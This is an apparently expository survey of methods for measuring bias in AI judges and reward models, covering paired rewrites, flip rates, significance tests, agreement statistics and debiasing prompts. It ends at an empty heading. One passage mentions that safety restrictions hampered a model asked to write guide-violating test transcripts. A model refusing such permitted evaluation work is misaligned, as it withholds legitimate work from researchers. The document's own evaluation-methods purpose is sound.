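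The judges did worst on the essays, which they marked from 1 to 6. Averaged over all the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact expected mark least often (37% of the time) and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often (53%). An exact match is a strict standard on this scale, and in the ordinal test GPT-4o's marks were off by an average of only 0.23 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.48.

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes impair judges' scoring more than changes of meaning do, but the essay results support this only weakly. Judges matched the expected mark for 35 to 52.5% of essays with altered layout, depending on the change, and for only 37.5% of unaltered essays. Marks for unaltered essays were off by about 0.8 points on average. One layout change raised this error to 1.3 points, but errors were smaller with the other two than with no change. Without the repeated runs on unaltered essays,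 a reader might have blamed all the failures on layout.

On the agent transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly passed 15 of the 16 edited to satisfy the marking guide, but correctly failed only 11 of the 16 edited to break it. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly passed 12 and correctly failed 14. Both judges were right on 26 of 32 transcripts, so you can't tell from overall accuracy that Claude is too lenient and Gemini too strict. For a safety evaluation, missed violations may be much more harmful than false alarms.

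Human reviewers changed 14 of the 16 transcripts meant to break the guide, mainly because safety restrictions had hampered the model editing them. They changed only 2 of the 16 meant to satisfy it. Some of Claude Opus 4.5's asymmetry could therefore come from one set having harder items. On the other three benchmarks, the reviewers accepted every variant without edits.

### When a rewrite changes more than intended

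*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates length bias with two answers about the benefits of exercise. The short one lists better heart health, stronger muscles and less stress. The long one also recommends 30 minutes a day, suggests jogging or cycling and mentions the hormone cortisol. A judge that prefers the long answer might be rewarding its length, its extra facts or its technical vocabulary.

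Awkward wording can also create an apparent bias. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) inserted correct and incorrect answers into direct or hedged sentence templates in several languages. In a pilot with 80 items, the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted 95% of the correct direct answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones. When the researchers read the errors, they found that some Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous. After they rewrote the templates and expanded the test to 5,120 items, the judge accepted 99.8% of the correct direct answers and 99.9% of the correct hedged ones.

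One bias remained after the repair. The judge could recognize a correct hedged answer, but when it had to choose between a direct and a hedged answer that were both correct, it chose the direct one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases.

Ballı's own experiment had a flaw that larger samples couldn't reveal. Three judges compared true answers with false ones written by a language model. One judge, GLM, scored about 64% on the Turkish pairs and 96% on the English ones. The gap appeared with 50 items and persisted with 500. Ballı found a plausible explanation in GLM's training data. The gap disappeared when a different model wrote the false answers, which seemed to show an interaction between the judge and the model writing the answers.

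The real cause was an output limit of five tokens (words or pieces of words). It was meant for the judges, which only had to answer "A" or "B", but was mistakenly also applied to the first model writing the false Turkish answers. Of that model's answers, 81% were the start of a polite opening such as "Of course", 12% were copies of the true answer, and the rest were other fragments. With the limit corrected, the judge scored 100%.

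Ballı found the fault only by reading the items, and recommends reading 15 to 20 from each generation set-up before calculating any results. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains no faulty items is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, a tester needs to read 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. Reading a small sample can therefore catch a broken generator but will often miss an occasional bad item.

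### Rewriting both versions

Even a competent rewriter tends to correct typos and smooth clumsy sentences, even when not asked to. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the effect of these edits along with that of the intended change.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. Suppose an answer y has the feature under test. A language model removes the feature, and then rewrites the result to put the feature back. The tester compares the two rewrites and leaves the original out:

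effect = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

Here R is the reward, Re(y, 0) is the answer rewritten without the feature, and the outer Re(…, 1) adds the feature back. If an answer starts without the feature, the rewriter adds it first and then removes it. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so the tidying edits it usually makes should cancel out.

The researchers tested this on film reviews with a feature that shouldn't affect the reward: whether the review began with a vowel. They put typos in 30% of the words, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so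 comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the whole set, adding more typos pushed the single-rewrite estimate further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and that their effect on the score adds to the feature's own effect. The first assumption is doubtful when the feature is length, because a model may invent details when asked for a longer answer and drop details when asked for a shorter one. Double rewriting would not remove that difference, so the tester still has to compare the facts in the two versions.

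Some features also don't fit every text. When Reber and colleagues used the method to vary sentiment, the rewriter turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether they should be "frustratingly square". It also tended to answer questions instead of rewriting them, until an instruction not to was added. Reading a sample is again the only safeguard. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

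For several leading reward models, the double-rewriting correction gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Much of the apparent length bias may therefore have come from other differences between those answers.

### Controls for length and position

A tester should measure the length of the finished items rather than rely on the instruction that produced them. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to expand 50 answers, but 16 came out shorter than the originals. Soumik therefore counted each verdict according to which answer was actually longer. For tests of other features, the two versions should be about the same length.

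The order of the answers needs a similar control. In Soumik's first set of formatting pairs, the answer with Markdown formatting (headings, bullets and bold text) always came first. A judge biased toward the first answer would have appeared biased toward Markdown. Soumik added a copy of every pair in the reverse order and averaged the results.

Soumik also used 25 pairs in which the longer answer was better, because the shorter one was a copy cut to about 40% of its length. These test whether a judge that ignores padding can still detect missing content. The table gives the preference for the longer answer on the pairs where the extra text was mostly filler, from −1 (always the shorter) to 1 (always the longer).

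| Judge | Preference for filler | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Three of the five judges reward length even when it adds little, and only the filler pairs show this. All five look good on the cut answers alone.

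The length of the original answers can also matter. Ballı put a bullet point in front of correct answers and checked whether judges preferred the bulleted version. With answers of one or two words, DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 24% of the time in English and 43% in Turkish. With Turkish answers of 16 words or more, it chose that version 81% of the time. A tester using only short answers would have reported a bias in the wrong direction for longer ones. The original answers should therefore resemble those the judge will mark in practice.

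### Blind human checks

Some differences in quality are visible only to a reader. Readers should see the two versions in random order, without knowing which one was edited or what the judge decided.

In Soumik's check, two people compared 30 of the formatting pairs in this way. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The formatting may have made the answers slightly easier to read, but not enough to explain the judges' preference. The check was small, and one of the two readers was Soumik. Soumik excluded a third reader, who picked the first answer in all 30 pairs.

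Bharadwaj and colleagues made a larger comparison, using pairs created by double rewriting. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and took the majority. The AI judges preferred flattering answers about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. But reward models that strongly preferred lists disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. Treating 50% as the correct rate would have exaggerated the bias towards lists.

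People can share a model's bias, so a human preference doesn't settle whether two answers are equally good. Reviewers asked "Which do you prefer?" may favor the more confident or polished text. For a test of padding, it is better to ask them whether both versions give the same facts and whether either contains an error.

If an item has a single right verdict, readers can check that verdict too. For *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), fourteen volunteers labeled new test items without seeing the intended labels. The researchers kept only the 368 items on which every label matched the intended one and nobody had raised a problem. This filter removes ambiguous items, but probably also some that are just difficult. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, two annotators who hadn't seen the judge's decisions agreed on 85 to 86% of answers. If careful readers disagree about an item, a judge's change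 of verdict on it is weak evidence of bias.

### One item worked by hand

Suppose a judge marks short explanations from 1 to 10 for accuracy and usefulness. Its specification requires it to ignore length unless the added text contains relevant information. The question is "What does the gap between lightning and thunder tell me?"

| Version | Text | Words | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: original | It tells you how far away the lightning was, because sound takes about three seconds to travel one kilometer. | 19 | Baseline |
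| B: padded | A, followed by: This is a question that many people wonder about, and it is always interesting to think about. | 36 | No higher than A |
| C: control of equal length | A, followed by: To estimate the distance in kilometers, count the seconds between flash and thunder and divide by three. | 36 | Higher than B |
| D: real error | A, with "thirty" in place of "three" | 19 | Lower than A |

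B and C both contain the whole of A, word for word, and D differs from A by one word. A program can check these properties. Blinded readers can confirm that B adds no information, that C adds some, and that D is wrong.

Three hypothetical judges might give these marks:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Judge 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Judge 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Judge 1 meets the specification. Judge 2 penalizes the error but gives filler the same bonus as useful advice. Judge 3 gives everything a 7. A tester with only A and B would find no difference between Judge 1 and Judge 3.

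Judge 2 might be rewarding the friendly tone of B's extra sentence rather than its length. A second padded version, with 17 words that blandly repeat the answer, would help separate the two explanations. Adding D's error to B creates a harder test, in which the judge has to mark a long wrong answer below a short right one. The tester would then build the same set of versions for many other questions, since the marks for one item could easily be due to chance.

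## Measuring a bias and how sure the measurement is

A full set of matched pairs gives the tester hundreds of small score differences, some caused by the feature under test and some by chance. The tester needs a number that summarizes these differences and an estimate of how far chance could have moved that number.

### Four measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
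| Mean paired score difference | For each pair, subtract the score without the feature from the score with it, then average | How many points is the feature worth? |
| Signed bias score | Share of pairs in which the feature wins minus share in which it loses, from −1 to 1 | Which way does the feature push verdicts, and how consistently? |
| Flip rate | Share of verdicts that change when the feature changes | How often does the verdict change at all? |
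| Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) | (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | How much better than chance does the judge match people's verdicts? |

The mean difference and the signed bias score can lead to different conclusions. Suppose padding raises the scores of 60 out of 100 answers by one point each, lowers 20 by three points each, and leaves the other 20 unchanged. The mean difference is zero, but the signed bias score is 0.40, because padding raises 40 more scores than it lowers, out of 100. The mean difference matters more if someone will average the scores, and the signed bias score matters more if someone will use them to pick the winner of each pair.

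A signed score of zero can also have two meanings. A judge that calls every pair a tie scores zero, and so does a judge that picks the padded answer half the time and the plain answer the other half. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately shows which case applies.

### A worked example with 200 answers

In this invented example, a judge marks 200 answers pass or fail, once plain and once padded with filler.

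| | Padded version passes | Padded version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain version passes** | 106 | 14 |
| **Plain version fails** | 38 | 42 |

Padding turns 38 fails into passes and 14 passes into fails, so the pass rate rises from 60% to 72%. The net effect is (38 − 14) ÷ 200, or 12 percentage points. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, this is both the mean paired difference and the signed bias score. The flip rate is (38 + 14) ÷ 200, or 26%.

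Another 200 answers would give a slightly different result. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For paired verdicts, where b and c are the flips in each direction and n is the number of pairs, it is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n = √(52 − 24²/200) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.035

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which gives about 5 to 19 points. The tester has good evidence of a bias but only a rough idea of its size.

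McNemar's test checks whether the flips favor one direction, leaving out the 148 verdicts that stayed the same. If padding had no overall tendency to help or harm, each of the 52 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is (|38 − 14| − 1)² ÷ 52 ≈ 10.2, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.001. A split at least as uneven as 38 to 14 would occur in about one of every thousand sets of 52 coin tosses.

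With 20,000 answers, even a net effect of one point could be statistically significant, so a small p-value doesn't mean that the bias is large. Whether 12 points is too much depends on the pass mark. Showing that a bias is small enough to accept requires a different test, called an equivalence test.

### Why a flip rate alone misleads

If padding had turned 26 fails into passes and 26 passes into fails, the flip rate would still be 26%, but the net effect would be zero.

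Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested show the same problem in real data. Swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict of Qwen 3 8B in 18.9% of pairs and that of Minimax M2.7 in 18.1%. But Qwen chose its favored position 69% of the time, and Minimax only 52%. Minimax was also less consistent when it judged the same pair again, so its flips look more like instability than bias.

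*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a test of twelve biases. It starts with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. For most of the biases, a language model rewrote the pair so that the worse answer gained the irrelevant feature and the better answer lost it. The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this was 384 of 3,777, or 10.2%.

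The number of verdicts that go from right to wrong doesn't measure bias by itself, because a judge that changed its verdicts at random would also turn some right verdicts into wrong ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. The net loss was 93 correct verdicts out of 4,504, or 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right.

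Much of Claude's 10.2% may therefore be instability. The bias is still statistically significant, however, and pooling all twelve biases in the two-way counts could partly hide a strong one. Claude's rate was 22.1% for attractive formatting and 1.7% for irrelevant specific detail.

A narrow interval around a flip rate doesn't show that the flips favour one direction. For one leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4% of correct verdicts became wrong, with an interval of 10.2 to 12.7%. But there were 288 flips in one direction and 243 in the other, which McNemar's test does not clearly distinguish from an even split (p = 0.056). The underlying scores give more information. The average margin by which the model scored the better answer above the worse one fell from 9.15 before the rewriting to 8.54 afterwards. A shift like this can matter in training even if it changes few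 verdicts.

### Running the same items again

The tester can find out how much of a flip rate is instability by running unchanged items more than once. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues did this in *Instability Floors* (2026) with an AI agent that makes clinical decisions. They ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per case, such as whether to admit the patient. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions.

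The rate at which judgments changed on a rerun ranged from 2.2% for transfers to intensive care to 17.9% for a warning about controlled drugs, for which the agent had no criteria. Vague instructions may explain part of that difference, so a tester who finds a high rate should check the marking guide. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor maker predicted it, so each judge needs its own reruns.

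A tempting next step is to compare the flip rate with the rerun rate and conclude that a judge is unbiased if the two are similar. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is wrong. Suppose a judge passes an answer with probability p when it is plain and q when it is padded. If the judge marks each version once, the probability that the verdicts differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

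Half the sum in square brackets is the average of the two versions' rerun flip rates. The bias, q − p, adds only its square. The table gives two hypothetical answers.

| Chance of passing, plain | Chance of passing, padded | Rerun flip rate, plain | Rerun flip rate, padded | Flip rate, plain against padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 32% | 18% | 26% |

Padding raises the chance of passing by 10 points in both cases but adds only one point to the flip rate. A tester who reran only the plain versions would see no excess flips for one answer and a lower flip rate than expected for the other. A signed measure avoids this problem because random flips in opposite directions tend to cancel. One run of each version is sufficient to test for an overall shift if there are enough items.

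In the example with 200 answers, the net effect of 12 points could account for as little as 1.4 points of the 26% flip rate (0.12² = 0.0144) if padding raised every answer's chance of passing equally. But if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, padding caused all 52 flips, including the 14 from pass to fail. Rerunning the judge on the same answers would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

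Taking the majority decision from repeated runs can also make a judge more consistent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this with five runs, the main model's rerun flip rate fell from 8.7% to 5.3%. Voting helps little when the model is evenly split on a case. The lower rate applies only to the five-run majority, so a developer who relies on it has to use five runs in practice.

Another option is to set the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks words, to zero. This eliminated conflicting answers in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own hardware, but a model on a commercial service still gave conflicting answers in 2.3% of comparisons.

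*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average flip rate of 13.6% between runs at a temperature of 1, so about 14 results on a 100-question benchmark would change in a rerun. A disagreement between two runs doesn't show which run was wrong, although the paper calls these results incorrect. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel, so if both directions are equally likely, the total would typically move by about four questions.

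Some instability doesn't appear in reruns. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, but almost any edit may change that score a little. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) therefore uses random edits as a control. For each deliberate swap, such as a different name, it makes 20 random word swaps of the same length in the same part of the text. If the random swaps change verdicts just as often, the model is sensitive to edits in general, and the flip rate is not evidence of a bias about names.

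### Typing errors that look like bias

Random changes to a text don't necessarily have random effects on its score. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI judges that look for social stereotypes. They wrote 42 questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two employees on a double shift lacked stamina. They combined each question with 91 pairs of names, and a language model answered all 3,822 versions. Four judges then decided whether each answer favored one of the two people or stayed neutral.

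A program added typos or informal spelling to the answers, or removed punctuation, without changing who or what they were about. The table shows how verdicts changed when each word of three letters or more had a 30% chance of a typo, a rate the researchers consider close to that of real user text.

| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
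| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Typos made the answers seem more biased to Llama, which changed about 11% of its neutral verdicts but only 0.1% of its biased ones. Its overall flip rate of 10.7% would have shown only that its verdicts were unstable, not that they shifted in one direction. The effect was weaker in the more stable judges, and the imbalance in GPT-5.4's flips could be due to chance.

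Someone who used Llama to compare newspaper articles with forum posts might find more bias in the posts simply because they contain more typos. Collecting more posts would only make the false result more precise. Rerunning the judge wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the researchers set the three open models to always give the most likely verdict. The tester needs a clean and a noisy version of the same texts.

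"Biased" here means only that the judge thought the answer favored one person. Ryu and colleagues didn't check whether the verdict matched a stereotype, and no human readers confirmed that the noisy answers kept their meaning. When the researchers combined typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation, 258 of Llama's 288 new biased verdicts were for the second person listed. Llama also chose that person more often on clean text, so the noise may have amplified an existing preference.

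### How many items are enough

If a judge gets 7 of 10 items right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Zhou and colleagues give the formula for this range, called the Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40 to 89% |
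| 70 of 100 | 60 to 78% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 67 to 73% |
| 10 of 10 | 72 to 100% |

A judge that gets all ten items right on a test could still be wrong more than a quarter of the time in general. Most of the published tests with RAND's harness were about this small, so a 20-point gap between two judges on one of them could easily be due to chance.

For matched pairs, the interval also depends on how often verdicts flip. It extends roughly 1.96 × √(flip rate ÷ number of pairs) to each side, or 7 points in the example with 200 answers. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs. With a steadier judge whose flip rate is 10%, the original 200 pairs would give an interval of about 4 points to each side.

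A test that is too small can miss a real effect. Soumik used 400 comparisons to test whether different prompts made judges agree more with people, which was enough to reliably detect only changes of about 4 to 5 points or more. Two of the five judges showed no significant improvement, but Soumik rightly doesn't conclude that the prompts had no effect on them.

These formulas assume that the items are independent, which is often untrue. The 3,822 answers in the typing test come from only 42 questions, so a few unusual questions could have produced most of the flips. Ryu and colleagues therefore also counted by question, using the combined noise. For Llama, flips toward bias outnumbered flips toward neutral in 41 questions and tied in the other. For Gemma, flips toward bias were more common in 14 questions and less common in 6, with 22 ties, a difference that could be chance.

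A bootstrap can handle such groups. As *C2-Faith* (2026) explains, the basic method draws a new sample from the existing items, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several items share a question, the tester should draw whole questions instead of single items.

Treating repeated comparisons of the same cases as independent can make a measurement look far more certain than it is. Bellibatlu and colleagues' rerun rate of 8.7% comes from 4,320 comparisons but only 16 patient cases. Resampling whole cases gives an interval of 5.6 to 11.7%, while treating every comparison as independent would give about 7.9 to 9.5%. More reruns of the same cases can't make up for having few cases. An earlier test with only four cases gave a rate of 13.6% and a different ranking of the decisions, which the researchers say misled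 them.

### Testing many biases at once

With a threshold of p < 0.05, each test of an unbiased judge has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A tester who runs 20 independent tests on the same judge has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Soumik made 20 comparisons between prompts and found five with p < 0.05. The Holm correction keeps the chance of at least one false positive across all the comparisons at or below 5%. With 20 comparisons, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold.

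| p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.0001 | 0.0025 | Significant |
| below 0.0001 | 0.0026 | Significant |
| 0.0009 | 0.0028 | Significant |
| 0.0039 | 0.0029 | Not significant, so stop |
| 0.011 | – | Not significant |

Three of the five results remain significant after the correction. The paper gives the number as two in some places, but its p-values support three. The padding result from the invented example, with p ≈ 0.001, would also remain significant as the smallest of 20 p-values.

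The correction has to cover every test the tester ran, including unreported ones, and it becomes strict when there are hundreds of tests. *When Names Change Verdicts* covers 330 combinations of model, subject and type of bias, and uses a more lenient method that limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. That method suits a broad search whose findings someone will test again, while Holm is better for a short list of biases that will decide whether a model is released.

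### What an agreement of 85% means

Matched pairs show whether a feature changes the score, but developers usually also want to know how well a judge agrees with people. Raw agreement can be high even when the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones. If people pass 85% of answers, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 85% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero for this judge because the agreement expected by chance is also 85%.

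Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa in the largest test of this kind so far. They collected about 541,000 verdicts from their 21 judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records human preferences, JudgeBench has one objectively correct answer per comparison, and RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

The 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, explains only part of it. The 85% also leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, whereas the kappa appears to include them. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement. Soumik counted ties on the same benchmark and found a similar level, with the best combination of judge and prompt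 reaching 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.549. A reader who sees "85% agreement" should therefore check both the kappa and how ties were handled.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when one verdict is very common. RewardBench's standard set-up for AI judges always puts the better answer first, so the correct verdict is always "first" and kappa is zero for every judge, however accurate. After Norman and colleagues randomized the order, the judges' kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

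Agreement on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of agreement on another. On MT-Bench, which compares a judge's choices with people's preferences, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B had similar kappas, 0.489 and 0.465. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognize correct answers, Claude reached 0.875 and Llama only 0.283.

### Separating the judge, the item and the feature

A low kappa doesn't show whether a judge disagrees with people at random or in a consistent way. Regression models can help separate the two by estimating how much each factor contributes to a score while holding the others constant. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) developed a regression framework at the UK AI Security Institute for assessing AI judges, which they call autograders, and describe it in *Skewed Score*.

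The simplest model explains each score by who gave it and which chatbot wrote the answer. Its judge effect measures how strict a judge is compared with the others. The tester can then add further terms:

- An item effect measures whether a question tends to get high or low scores from everyone.
- A judge-by-item effect measures whether a judge is unusually strict or lenient on particular questions.
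- A judge-by-chatbot effect can reveal a judge that favors answers from its own model family.
- A feature effect, such as length, measures how the score changes as the feature increases.

For a judge that chooses between two answers, the length model has this form:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = overall tendency + pair effect + judge effect + b × length difference

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers the first answer. The pair effect depends on which two chatbots wrote the answers, and the judge effect is that judge's general tendency to prefer the first answer. Each judge has its own b, its sensitivity to length. In an invented example, b is 0.4 per 100 extra words. If the judge would otherwise choose each answer half the time, making the first answer 100 words longer raises its chance of winning to 60%, and making it 200 words longer raises it to 69%.

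For marks from 1 to 10, Dubois and colleagues use a version of the model that doesn't assume equal steps between marks, since the step from 5 to 6 may represent a bigger improvement than the step from 9 to 10. They fit the models with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single estimate. If some judges have marked only a few answers, the model can also use the scores of similar judges.

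In one of their examples, human and AI judges scored the same answers, and a measure of agreement similar to kappa came out below zero. The regression found that people consistently gave higher marks than the AI judges, but found little sign that judges differed on particular questions. When the researchers removed each judge's average strictness, agreement was much higher. Most of the disagreement was a constant difference in strictness, which a developer can correct far more easily than random disagreement.

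All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but are not evidence about real judges. The length model also can't separate the effect of length from that of completeness, however much data the tester collects, unless the regression includes a measure of both. Dubois and colleagues estimate a separate b for the human grader. This helps because a judge that is much more sensitive to length than people are is probably not just rewarding better content, although people can have a length bias too.

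Fitting the same regression to matched pairs gives a cleaner estimate, because the item effect then accounts for some questions being harder than others. Soumik used a regression with item effects to compare prompts, with every judge marking the same 400 pairs under each prompt.

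## What developers change and what each change can do

A developer who finds a bias can change the prompt or procedure, adjust the finished scores, edit the numbers inside the model, or retrain it. Anyone can reword a judge's prompt, but editing a model's internals requires access to them, and retraining also takes data and computing time. (For scores given to people, developers can also reweight the training data or choose a different target.)

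### Warnings and self-critique

The simplest fix is a sentence in the judge's prompt that names a bias and warns against it. Another is self-critique, in which the judge gives a verdict, checks it for signs of the bias, and decides again. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on three judges and seven biases, with 500 items per bias. Self-critique improved the results in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. Warnings improved them in 13 and made them slightly worse in 7.

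The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for two of the biases. In the authority items, a language model added invented citations only to the wrong answer.

| Bias | Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| Authority | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Authority | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
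| Length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| Length | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Length | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |

Of the 106 authority items that Claude got wrong with the standard prompt, self-critique corrected 28 and a warning corrected 62. In its critiques, Claude often identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

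These items can't reveal overcorrection because the invented citation always came with the wrong answer, so a judge that penalized every citation would get every item right. To find out whether a warned judge still gives credit for good citations, a tester needs items in which the citation supports the better answer.

Self-critique also sometimes works better when the developer knows which bias to name. With a prompt that mentioned only "any systematic bias", Claude's accuracy on the length items rose to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the prompt named length. For two other biases, the general prompt did just as well. With either prompt, self-critique needs extra model calls for every verdict.

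Developers can also use a separate model trained to detect biased verdicts. Yin and colleagues tested one, RBD-8B, that was trained on examples of four biases. On the three other biases, it lowered accuracy in five of nine cases. It also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers was swapped, even though its training had covered position bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 84% to 60%.

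A strong warning can make a judge rate too many pairs as equal. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) calls this resolution loss and studies it with five prompts, ranging from a plain request for a preference to a strict instruction about ties. The test includes 100 pairs with a moderate gap in quality, and in 91 of them both human readers thought the answer without the citation was better. A judge that rates those pairs as ties may look free of citation bias even though it has stopped detecting a real difference in quality.

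The same paper tests TRACE, a method that removes the cue before the judge sees it. TRACE strips out how an answer presents its sources but keeps the conclusion, the reasoning and any gaps in the support. The judge then compares the stripped versions. This method would be better suited to judging quiz answers than legal memos.

### Order swaps, rubrics and panels

Soumik compared nine procedures, including a basic prompt, on five judges. With the basic prompt, the signed bias score for Markdown formatting ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while position bias was at most 0.04. Position bias was measured on pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie, so the score may understate the bias when answers differ.

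The table shows the main results, as percentage agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench pairs, for the basic prompt and four other procedures. "Swap" means judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts disagree. "Rubric" means scoring five criteria before the verdict, and "reasoning" means first analyzing the answers step by step. "Combined" uses all three.

| Judge | Basic | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
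|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

Claude improved with reasoning and with the combined procedure, and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved with the combined procedure. No other gains survived the Holm correction, and nothing clearly helped GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best result, from Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined procedure, was also one of the cheapest, at about $0.001 per verdict. The same procedure cost about $0.015 per verdict with Claude.

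Swapping works partly by producing ties. People had called 24% of these pairs ties, but Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 4% ties with the basic prompt and 13% with swapping. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive, a tie is always a mistake, and swapping lowered the accuracy of all five judges by 1.5 to 11 points. The combined procedure cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, while reasoning alone raised Claude's from 74% to 87%. A developer who expects clear winners could send pairs whose verdict changes with the order to a person instead of recording them as ties.

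A judge can agree more with people and still be biased. The combined procedure raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, but Claude's preference for Markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73. On the 50 pairs padded with filler, the same procedure shifted four of the five judges toward the longer answer, including GPT-4o, which went from −0.04 to +0.28. Chen and colleagues could predict two thirds of the human votes on MT-Bench from surface form alone, so those votes may favor such features too. Reasoning reduced the preference for Markdown, but only to 0.49 in Claude and 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

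A panel of judges reduces errors that differ between its members, but it can amplify a bias they share. Suppose three judges each independently pick the formatted answer in 80% of pairs that differ only in formatting. At least two of them will pick it in about 90% of pairs, so the majority vote is more biased than any single judge. Soumik cites Verga and colleagues (2024), who found diverse panels more reliable, and Ma and colleagues (2025), who found that adding judges can amplify some biases. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly prefer Markdown, so a panel of those four would probably prefer it too.

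### Subtracting the effect of length

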